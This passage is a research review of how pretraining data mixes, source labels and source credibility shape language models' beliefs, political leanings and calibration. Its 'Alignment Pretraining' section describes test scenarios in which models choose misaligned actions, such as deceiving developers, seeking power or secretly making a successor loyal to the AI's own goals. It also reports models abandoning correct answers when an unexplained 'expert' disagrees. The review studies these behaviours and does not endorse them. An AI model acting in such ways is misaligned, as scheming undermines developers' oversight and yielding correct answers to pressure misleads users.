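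A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, scored a point higher than one trained normally on the same amount of text. It matched a normal model trained on 240 billion tokens, which is the basis for the paper's figure of 33% less data. Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA is the closest to a test of contested questions, because it tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The model scored 38.5% on it, compared with 35.2% for the normal model trained on the same amount of text. But the normal model trained on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8%, and each figure comes from a single training run.

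Gao and colleagues then changed the label to find out what the model was getting from it:

| Label in front of each document | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| The site's domain name | 56.7% |
| The domain name scrambled into a random string | 56.7% |
| A two- or three-word topic written by another model | 56.6% |
| The domain name for the most common 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4% |
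| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |

Scrambled addresses worked as well as real ones, so the benefit can't depend on recognising a famous name or a government address. The model only needs to know which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and prioritise them, or it may just organise the text better, regardless of quality. The result for topic labels gives some support to the second explanation, because a topic doesn't identify the publisher. It isn't conclusive, since some topics attract better writing than others.

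Addresses also affect the finished model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt. With the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, it scored 60.9%, and with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, it scored 53.6%. The parameters were the same each time, so a single model can give different answers depending on the kind of source the prompt suggests. If *s* stands for the kind of source, the model's probability for answer *a* to question *q* is

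$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_s p(a \mid q, s)\, p(s \mid q)$$

Suppose a model gives a minority position 3% probability in text that resembles a medical journal and 60% in text that resembles a patients' forum. If the model infers from a question's wording that the source is a journal with 80% probability and a forum with 20%, it gives the minority position 14.4%. If a forum's web address precedes the question, it gives the position 60%. A test without an address would miss most of what the model had learned about that position.

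Labels have to be fairly detailed to help. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Training on 60 billion tokens matched normal training on 100 billion when each page was labelled with either its full address or its quality score to one decimal place. Quality scores rounded to three levels made no difference, and combining the address with the detailed score worked no better in the end than using one of them. Labels that grade publishers as low, medium or high in credibility might therefore be too coarse to speed up training, though Fan and colleagues did not test credibility ratings.

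At least one released model has already been trained on text with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes prefixing each training text with its content type, language, domain and source.

### When source labels hurt

A model that usually sees the source stated has less need to work it out from the text. In the formula above, it may learn $p(a \mid q, s)$ well and $p(s \mid q)$ badly. Higuchi and colleagues found this trade-off in experiments with artificial grammars. They generated strings of symbols from 32 combinations of grammatical rules. Five labels identified the combination, and half of the training strings came with some or all of these labels. The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, without labels, and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

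| Labels shown in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Three of the five | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Given only five symbols, the model trained with all the labels never produced a grammatical string. Given 25, both models trained with labels did slightly better than the one trained without them. A one-line question about a medical dispute may resemble the five-symbol case, because it contains few clues about what kind of source the answer should come from. But real words are much more informative than these symbols, and MeCo's gains on ordinary benchmarks suggest that the problem is milder in natural language.

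Higuchi and colleagues report that expected calibration error fell during training whether or not the model saw labels, with no significant difference between the two cases. This is weak evidence that labels don't harm calibration. The average loss for predicting the next symbol didn't differ either, even at the position where the models' ability to finish a string had collapsed. Calibration error averaged over single symbols could likewise miss a problem that appears only when a model writes a whole answer.

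### Which source wins inside a prompt

Other researchers study finished models by putting conflicting claims in a prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the test measures how it uses sources, not how it learns from them. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) this way, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters each. It used 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each table came from an invented source. The models therefore couldn't rely on anything they had learned about the particular facts or publishers.

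The study measured how much the probability of an answer changed when the sources were named. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made little difference. Popularity, which a crawler or a Reddit score can build into a corpus, therefore also affects which claims a model favours.

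Nothing in these prompts showed which table was right, so a cautious model would decline to choose. In another version, the models could answer that the question was unanswerable. When the sources were named, only one of the 13 models gave that answer an average probability above 50%, and six gave it less than 3%.

To measure the effect of repetition mentioned earlier, the researchers set one table from a government agency against a rival claim from social media, and changed how the rival claim appeared:

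| Rival claim from social media | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

In both cases with two tables, every model switched to the social media claim. Printing the same user's claim twice had a much larger effect than naming a second witness, although a second witness should count for more than a repetition. In a similar test on a small model, the training against repetition cut the effect from 33.2 points to 7.2.

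*Whose Facts Win?* used tables to remove differences in style. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) kept those differences in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using real web text without its address. They collected paragraphs that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, showed a model one paragraph from each side and asked it for a yes or no. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

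Adding scientific references to a paragraph, or rewriting it in a more objective tone, left its win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and references may influence newer models more. If the result still holds, scholarly presentation can help a dissenting paper pass a quality filter and enter the corpus, but it gives the paper little advantage when it appears beside a rival in a model's prompt.

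### Disagreement from an expert

A named authority can also make a model drop a correct answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After the model answered, they told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, without giving a reason. In one version the other assistant was anonymous, and in the other it was a specialist in the field.

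| Model | Right answers changed: anonymous, expert | Wrong answers changed: anonymous, expert | Change in accuracy after expert disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0%, 16.9% | 21.6%, 28.2% | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0%, 23.3% | 16.1%, 26.1% | −16.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6%, 10.2% | 20.2%, 22.6% | −6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1%, 15.5% | 57.7%, 62.0% | −2.3 points |
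| Mistral 7B | 8.0%, 11.4% | 48.8%, 65.6% | −1.9 points |

All five models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones when an expert disagreed, and all five still lost accuracy, because most of their initial answers were right. If a fraction *a* of initial answers is right, and the model changes right answers at rate *h* and wrong ones at rate *b*, accuracy rises only when

$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

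GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time at first, so it needed to change wrong answers 6.7 times as often as right ones. The actual ratio was 1.7.

The expert label accounts for only part of the loss in accuracy. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4 points, and did not clearly change Claude Sonnet 4's. In a stricter test where both sources gave the same two-sentence argument, the label still made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often, and four newer models 2.0 points more often on average.

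Tang and Lin repeated the original test on 250 questions with somewhat different prompts, and results varied among those newer models. GPT-5.6-terra changed 12.6% of its right answers when an expert disagreed and 5.8% when the source was anonymous. Claude Opus 4.8 changed 1.4% when an expert disagreed, and was the only one of the nine models that didn't lose accuracy.

These figures don't show that deferring to real experts is a mistake. The assistant always contradicted the model, so the supposed expert was right only when the model was wrong, which was 10% to 17% of the time for the five main models. Suppose instead that the expert is right with probability *r* and makes errors independently of the model. After a disagreement, the odds that the model's answer is right are

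$$\frac{a(1-r)}{(1-a)\,r}$$

Suppose the model is 87% confident in *a* and an expert disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 26% if the expert is right 95% of the time, but only to 63% if the expert is right 80% of the time. Changing the answer makes sense only if the expert is more reliable than the model. Tang and Lin accept that a label can carry this kind of information. But the excerpt was in the model's context throughout, and an unsupported contradiction added no information to it.

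In a separate set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers when a specialist disagreed, but only 1.4% when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong. Dissenters who admit uncertainty may therefore have less influence on a model than equally well-informed people who don't.

### From prompts back to pretraining

A preference for a source in a prompt is different from a belief formed in pretraining. When a prompt names a source, the model can use the name to choose between two claims. A belief from pretraining shows up when the question names no source. A model might give a minority position a 3% probability when asked directly and still adopt it when the prompt contains a government page that supports it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this difference in a version of their experiment that put definitions directly before the questions. The model used the definitions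 to answer, but it didn't learn to absorb more from text tagged as reliable.

Models probably learn which sources to trust from their training data. *Whose Facts Win?* argues that training text contains people's views on credibility and that models learn these views from it. Its tests used invented sources, so the models' preferences must come from general patterns, such as how government agencies and newspapers are named. MeCo gives more direct evidence, because web addresses that the model had seen only in pretraining changed its answers when they appeared in a prompt.

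A model that favours government agencies in a prompt may also absorb more from their pages during pretraining. This is the important question for reputation weighting, but no published experiment appears to have tested it with real publishers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that models can absorb more from some text than from other text, but only with artificial tags and toy data. They name real training data as the next step.

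Post-training could also explain some of the preferences. All 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* had been post-trained, and the people or models that rate an assistant's answers may prefer answers that agree with official sources. Running the same test on base models, which the developers of all four model families have released, would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

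## Effects of data mixtures on a model's beliefs and opinions

Researchers have compared the positions models take with those in their training text, and some have changed the text to see whether the models' positions change too. Most of this work concerns politics, where many questions are partly about values and calibration doesn't apply. It can still show how strongly the mix of sources affects the views a model expresses.

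### Political leanings in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political leanings of both training corpora and models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families with public training data. They drew a random sample of between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including documents that had no political content.

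| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 (OLMo 3, main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino3 (OLMo 3, last part of pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3's instruction data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
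| OLMo 3's preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The classifier makes errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may understate how much left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. It also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. It labelled only 6% of Dolma3's documents as political, so even if it mislabelled neutral web pages at a much lower rate, they could account for many of that 6%. The ratios are more useful for comparing corpora than for describing any one of them.

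Another classifier judged whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as expanding welfare or restricting migration. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus's stance is

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

A corpus with 60 supporting documents and 40 opposing ones has a stance of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ceron and colleagues placed the models on the same scale using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They worded each statement in six ways, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

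The table's last column compares the two sets of stances, whose correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with its training data. Five of these pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average mostly describes that model family. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, and many of its answers were invalid.

### What a correlation across eight issues can show

Each of these correlations rests on eight data points, one per policy. For Falcon2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

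A larger problem is that the stances in the four pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two, that a model's views would match almost any of them. If Falcon2's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, and RefinedWeb's correlate at 0.96 with Dolma3's, then by the formula given earlier for three linked correlations, Falcon2's must correlate with Dolma3's at 0.71 or more, even though Falcon2 never trained on Dolma3. A high correlation therefore doesn't identify the corpus that a model learned from, let alone the documents.

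People who write English web pages may also lean the same way as the people who write instruction data and rate assistants' answers, so a model's lean could match its corpus because of post-training rather than pretraining. This is less of a worry for OLMo 3's base model, which leaned in the same direction as the later versions before any post-training.

Even if the link is causal, the correlation doesn't show how much a model's stance changes when the corpus's does. The correlation would be 1 whether the model's stance on every policy were half as strong as the corpus's or twice as strong. The result is therefore compatible with the frequency matching described earlier, but also with a model that exaggerates or understates the majority view. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations associative and say the results don't show that altering the data would shift a model's behaviour in proportion.

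### Filtering and political balance

Comparing Dolma3 with Dolmino3 is more informative about quality filters. OLMo 3's developers used Dolma3, a broad collection, for 90% of the base model's training computation, and the smaller, more heavily filtered Dolmino3 for the rest. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 1.77 in Dolma3 and slightly lower, at 1.66, in Dolmino3. A filter that kept left-leaning documents twice as often as right-leaning ones would have raised the ratio to 3.54.

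This suggests that the filtering step does not have a large political effect, at least on the left–right balance. It also fits the earlier finding that filters respond mainly to style and subject, since writers on both sides produce polished articles about similar subjects. RefinedWeb and The Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four, lean further left than either OLMo 3 corpus.

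The comparison isn't a clean before-and-after test, because Dolmino3 has its own mix of sources. Its left–right balance could also have stayed the same while some less common position disappeared, since left–right labels don't record, for example, whether a document questions a medical guideline.

Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 of the most visited American news sites, 74 of which they classed as left-leaning. These sites' share of documents fell from about 1.3% in Dolma3 to 0.12% in Dolmino3. A corpus can therefore lose most of its text from well-known news publishers with little change in its overall political balance.

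### Leaving out whole sources

The direct way to test a source's effect is to train one model with it and another without it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, an early and unusually large set of such experiments. They trained 28 1.5-billion-parameter models. For nine of them, they left one kind of source out of The Pile, a collection of 22 hand-picked datasets. They then gave every model the same further training in answering questions and compared each with a model trained on the full collection.

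| Source left out | Share of The Pile | Change in question-answering score | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +4.2% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −6.2% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% | −5.2% |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | −1.2% |

Removing Common Crawl, which made up 27% of the collection, lowered the question-answering score the most, by 4.8%. A source's prestige was a poor predictor of its value. Removing academic papers made almost no difference on average, and the score on questions about academic subjects rose by 2.2%. But removing PubMed's biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

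Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter trained to recognise text like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The mildest version removed 9% of a web corpus and raised the average question-answering score by 2.5%. But quality filtering increased toxic output, even though Wikipedia and the selected websites have a good reputation.

None of these tests measured what the models believed about disputed matters. The questions had agreed answers, so a model could have lost a dissenting view entirely without scoring lower. The ablations show that removing a respected source can have little effect on general performance, but they can't show how it affects the range of views a model can report.

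### News diets and partisan text

Other researchers changed the training text and did measure opinions. Two studies from 2023 used models that are very old and tiny by current standards, and each took an already trained model and trained it further on added text instead of training from scratch.

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They trained separate copies, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio in spring 2020. Each copy then completed sentences based on survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". A word's score was the probability the copy gave it divided by the probability the original BERT gave it, so a score of 1.5 meant the outlet's coverage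 had made the word 1.5 times as probable.

These scores correlated at 0.46 with the answers of Americans who named the same outlet as their main source of news. The original BERT, which was not trained on news from 2020, reached 0.27, so some of the agreement came from general knowledge of epidemics and how people write. When Chu and colleagues tried the method on 22 questions about the economy, the correlation was only 0.10.

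The Fox copy put more weight than the CNN copy on the coronavirus being a "minor" threat to Americans' health. This example is more relevant to calibration than most political ones because the question is largely factual. The training sentences closest in meaning to that claim agreed with it more often in Fox's coverage than in CNN's. Chu and colleagues caution that their work doesn't measure the causal effect of news on people. Readers may choose an outlet because they already agree with it. But the researchers chose each copy's news, so differences between the copies are better evidence that the text changed the models' answers.

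In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on six corpora of similar size. The corpora covered left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from both news sites and Reddit. The researchers then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10.

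Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right, but usually not far. These were RoBERTa's average changes:

| Added text | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Training on partisan text changed scores on the political compass test by 3% to 8% of its 20-point range. The largest change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test has vague statements and an unclear scoring method, so small changes in score are hard to interpret.

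Reddit posts had more effect on RoBERTa's social score, and news had more effect on its economic score. The corpora were about the same size, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Feng and colleagues suspect the cause is subject matter, because news outlets often report on the economy, while political discussion on social media tends to focus on social controversies. If so, doubling the weight of newspapers and halving that of forums may shift a model's opinions much more on some subjects than on others. A developer could not tell this from the token counts alone.

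The partisan text also affected judgements about facts. Feng and colleagues used the same labelled examples to train different versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. Versions previously trained on left-wing text were more likely to flag false claims from right-leaning outlets and less likely to flag those from outlets such as CNN. Versions trained on right-wing text showed the opposite pattern. RoBERTa scored 88.8% without partisan text and 86.0% after training on right-wing Reddit posts.

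Combining the partisan versions raised the score to 90.9%. This is some evidence that a range of viewpoints helps with factual questions, because versions from one side may correct errors made by the other. But combinations of models usually beat single models whatever their politics, so part of the gain may be unrelated to viewpoints.

### News scripted by the state

Governments can flood a language with text that repeats one position, and Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what this does to a model in *State media control influences large language models*. They continued pretraining Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

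- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic, year and length
- random Chinese web pages that did not match known state text

They then gave every version the same English instruction training and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version with no added Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the answers were judged more favourable. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less often. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the version trained on scripted news said it was not and called the country a democracy, while the version trained on web pages said it was an autocracy.

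This is a stronger test than the 2023 experiments because the matched articles covered similar subjects in similar years, so the difference between scripted and unscripted news must come from how the articles presented events. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The new text was also better placed to influence the model than text in an ordinary corpus, because it came at the end of training and there was little other Chinese text. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

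State text is common enough in real corpora to matter. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, and found that 1.64% of documents shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from a state-backed app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up a much larger part of the web in some languages with little text online, up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

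Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other sites that had copied or reused the wording, so a developer who gave every government and news site a weight of zero would remove only about an eighth of this text. Weighting by publisher works badly when other sites widely reuse a publisher's text.

Reference works can have the same problem. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Yang and Roberts, who trained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used) on two Chinese encyclopedias. Embeddings from Baidu Baike, which is heavily censored, had more negative associations with democracy and elections than those from Chinese Wikipedia. A filter that treats encyclopedias as examples of good text could favour either outlook, depending on which encyclopedia its makers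 chose.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits this account. Raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had been used. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These comparisons are correlational, and cultural differences between languages could explain part of the pattern.

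### Changing what a corpus contains about one subject

All the interventions on opinion described so far added text to a finished model. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the text about how AI systems behave. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on an ordinary web corpus. For another, they used lists of words and phrases to find and remove text about AI, which was 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained two more models on the ordinary corpus plus artificial news articles, research papers, stories and other documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set of these documents, AI systems deceived people, sought power or otherwise acted against their developers' intentions. In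 the other set, AI systems considered such actions but behaved well.

The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

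| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of well-chosen text had a much larger effect than removing 9.3% of the corpus. The added documents were unusually concentrated, with about 2,800 for each situation in the first set, but the effect was just as clear in situations they didn't cover. If the same holds for factual disputes, a developer worried about losing a minority position could do more by adding clear statements of it than by loosening a filter. Tice and colleagues did not test that, and their questions measure how a model expects an AI assistant to act rather than what it believes about the world.

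Much of the difference survived post-training. Both models received the same training on instructions and preferences, and were tested with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. This suggests that developers can't rely on post-training to undo the effects of a data mixture, although the post-training here was simpler than in commercial models and didn't target these behaviours.

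After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. By analogy, a model that has read a discredited theory might be easier to train to reject it than one that hasn't, which would be an argument against filtering such theories out. These models were run with only one random seed, so the result could also be chance. The models given documents about well-behaved AI had slightly lower general ability, with average benchmark scores of 45% to 47%, compared with 49% for the ordinary model.

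Timing also mattered. The post-trained model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the researchers spread the well-behaved documents throughout training, and 15.2% of the time when they saved them for the last 1% and used about a tenth as many tokens. The formula for a source's share of the training text ignores order, so it would badly underestimate the influence of documents that come last. OLMo 3's developers put their most heavily filtered text at the end of training. If the effect is general, the sources that such a filter favours influence the finished model more than their share of the tokens suggests.

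## Effects of data mixtures on a model's confidence

The experiments on partisan text and state news measured which answers a model came to favour, but not whether its confidence still matched its accuracy. *The Magic Correlations*, by researchers at Google and the Swiss university EPFL, comes closest to measuring that. It compares models trained on different data mixtures, some of which included FineWeb-Edu, the web text that a classifier selected for its educational style.

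### Nine mixtures, before and after fine-tuning

The researchers trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each of nine mixtures. Web text from RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM made up 65%, 45% or 25% of each mixture, and the rest was computer code and curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. The researchers report training the smaller models on 12 billion tokens and the larger ones on 52 billion, but their listed settings imply about 210 billion for both. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection of instructions and example answers.

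The researchers tested the models on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. For each benchmark, they recorded each model's accuracy and its confidence, meaning the average probability it gave to the answer it chose. They calculated the correlation between the two across the benchmarks in a category. A correlation near 1 means the model was most confident on the benchmarks where it did best.

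These were the changes, before fine-tuning, when FineWeb-Edu replaced RefinedWeb:

| Category | Accuracy, 240M | Accuracy, 1B | Correlation, 240M | Correlation, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | −0.9 points | −0.7 points | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Science | +2.1 points | +2.5 points | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Language inference | +5.0 points | −4.4 points | −0.80 | +0.16 |
| Word and sentence meaning | +1.0 points | −1.3 points | +0.13 | −0.06 |

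The largest changes were in language inference, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another. In the smaller models, the correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.12 even though accuracy improved. In the larger models, it rose only from −0.26 to −0.10, and accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that strict educational filtering can preserve accuracy while damaging calibration, and warn developers against choosing data based on small models alone.

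Fine-tuning changed many of the correlations:

| Parameters | Web text | Language inference: before, after | Word and sentence meaning: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million | RefinedWeb | 0.68, 0.43 | −0.21, −0.42 |
| 240 million | FineWeb-Edu | −0.12, 0.31 | −0.08, −0.31 |
| 240 million | DCLM | 0.54, 0.09 | −0.22, −0.34 |
| 1 billion | RefinedWeb | −0.26, 0.66 | −0.07, 0.11 |
| 1 billion | FineWeb-Edu | −0.10, 0.42 | −0.13, −0.44 |
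| 1 billion | DCLM | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.01, −0.15 |

After fine-tuning, the gap between the two small models on language inference shrank from 0.80 to 0.12. Among the larger models, FineWeb-Edu went from slightly ahead of RefinedWeb to well behind it, and a gap of 0.55 opened on word and sentence meaning. Across all nine mixtures, those with higher language-inference correlations before fine-tuning tended to have lower ones afterwards (r = −0.4 at both sizes), but with only nine mixtures this trend is not significant.

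The effect on accuracy is less clear. The paper reports that the reversal on language inference weakened but persisted after fine-tuning, but in one of its tables the larger FineWeb-Edu models score slightly higher than the RefinedWeb ones (44.1% against 43.2%). Only the science results were consistent. FineWeb-Edu models were more accurate at both sizes, and the correlation stayed between 0.68 and 0.85 for every web source, before and after fine-tuning.

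### Problems with the measure

The correlation between a model's accuracy and its confidence across benchmarks shows whether the two rise together, whereas calibration error measures the gap between them. Suppose a model's accuracy on four benchmarks is 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and its confidence is 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The correlation is 1, yet the model is 30 points overconfident on every benchmark. Another model has accuracies of 50%, 51%, 52% and 53% and confidences of 53%, 52%, 51% and 50%. Its correlation is −1, but its confidence is never more than three points out. Because the correlation compares whole benchmarks and never compares right answers with wrong ones, negative values don't support the paper's conclusion that models are more confident when they are wrong.

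The language-inference category has only four benchmarks. One of them has 56 questions, so its accuracy alone is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Based on the published figures, the researchers appear to have pooled the three mixtures that shared a web source, which would give 12 data points per correlation. If those data points were independent, the fall in correlation from 0.68 to −0.12 would be barely significant (p = 0.04). With only four independent data points, p would be about 0.5. The fall is also the largest of the eight differences in the first table, and the largest of eight differences will often look impressive by chance.

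Another problem is that the models could barely do these tasks. Two of the four benchmarks offer two answers and two offer three, so random guessing would average 41.7%. After fine-tuning, the larger models averaged 43% to 44%. A model that guesses will be right more often on the two-answer benchmarks, and it will also be more confident on them, because its top answer can't have a probability below 50%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy can therefore be high even when the model performs at chance.

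Comparing RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu also changes the code data, because mixtures with RefinedWeb took their code from a different collection than the others. DCLM is a cleaner comparison for FineWeb-Edu because their mixtures used the same code source. Before fine-tuning, the small FineWeb-Edu models were 0.66 below the DCLM ones on language inference, so the different code probably doesn't explain the original fall. After fine-tuning, they were 0.22 above the DCLM models.

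Changing the share of code moved the measure just as much, with no clear pattern. In the larger models, before fine-tuning, the language-inference correlation was −0.32 with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and 0.26 with 45%. These swings suggest that much of the variation is noise.

Two studies that measured calibration error directly are less worrying, though neither compared data mixtures. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some base models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and Higuchi and colleagues found no significant effect of source labels on calibration error.

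None of the 20 benchmarks asks a contested question, and the science ones are mostly school-level. Even a solid result on the benchmarks would only show the effect of filtering for educational style, which is at best a proxy for reputation.

### Models that differ only in their data

Models from different developers differ in design and training method as well as data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data. *DataDecide* (2025) avoids this problem with a public set of models trained on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with more than 30,000 saved checkpoints. Researchers can take two models of the same size, trained in the same way on different corpora, and test both on their own questions without paying for any pretraining. They can also use the checkpoints to see whether a difference lasts or comes and goes during training.

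Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, used the set for a small test of this kind. They had collected 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans, mothers and fathers, and had people from each community rate the author's distress as "none", "mild" or "moderate or worse". They then gave the posts to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the full Dolma 1.7 corpus, and to versions trained without certain parts of it, such as FLAN, a collection of instruction examples.

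| Who or what judged | None | Mild | Moderate or worse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community members | 23.0% | 37.3% | 39.7% | |
| Model trained on the full corpus | 39.3% | 50.6% | 9.9% | 0.316 |
| Without code | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0% | 0.145 |
| Without maths and code | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.125 |
| Without Reddit | 1.2% | 98.7% | 0% | 0.187 |
| Without FLAN | 14.4% | 84.3% | 0.2% | 0.262 |

The score is macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. The model pretrained without Reddit data labeled almost every post mildly distressed, while the one pretrained without code labeled almost every post free of distress. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the pretraining mixture affects how a model uses a severity scale, and that errors of this kind can begin before post-training.

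The mixture clearly changed the answers, but probably not through any understanding of distress. Picking labels at random would score about 0.33, slightly better than the model trained on the full corpus. Always answering "none" would score 0.125, the same as the model trained without maths and code. So none of the models could do the task, and removing data changed their default answer.

It is surprising that training on code affects how models judge distress. The study's standard prompt asks for an answer in a format that programmers use, so if the small models got the same prompt, those trained without code may have struggled with the format.

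The probe didn't measure confidence, but its result is a reason for caution when testing small models on disputed questions. If a model can't do the task, changing its training data may shift its default answer in a way that looks like a change of opinion.

### Confidence on disputed questions

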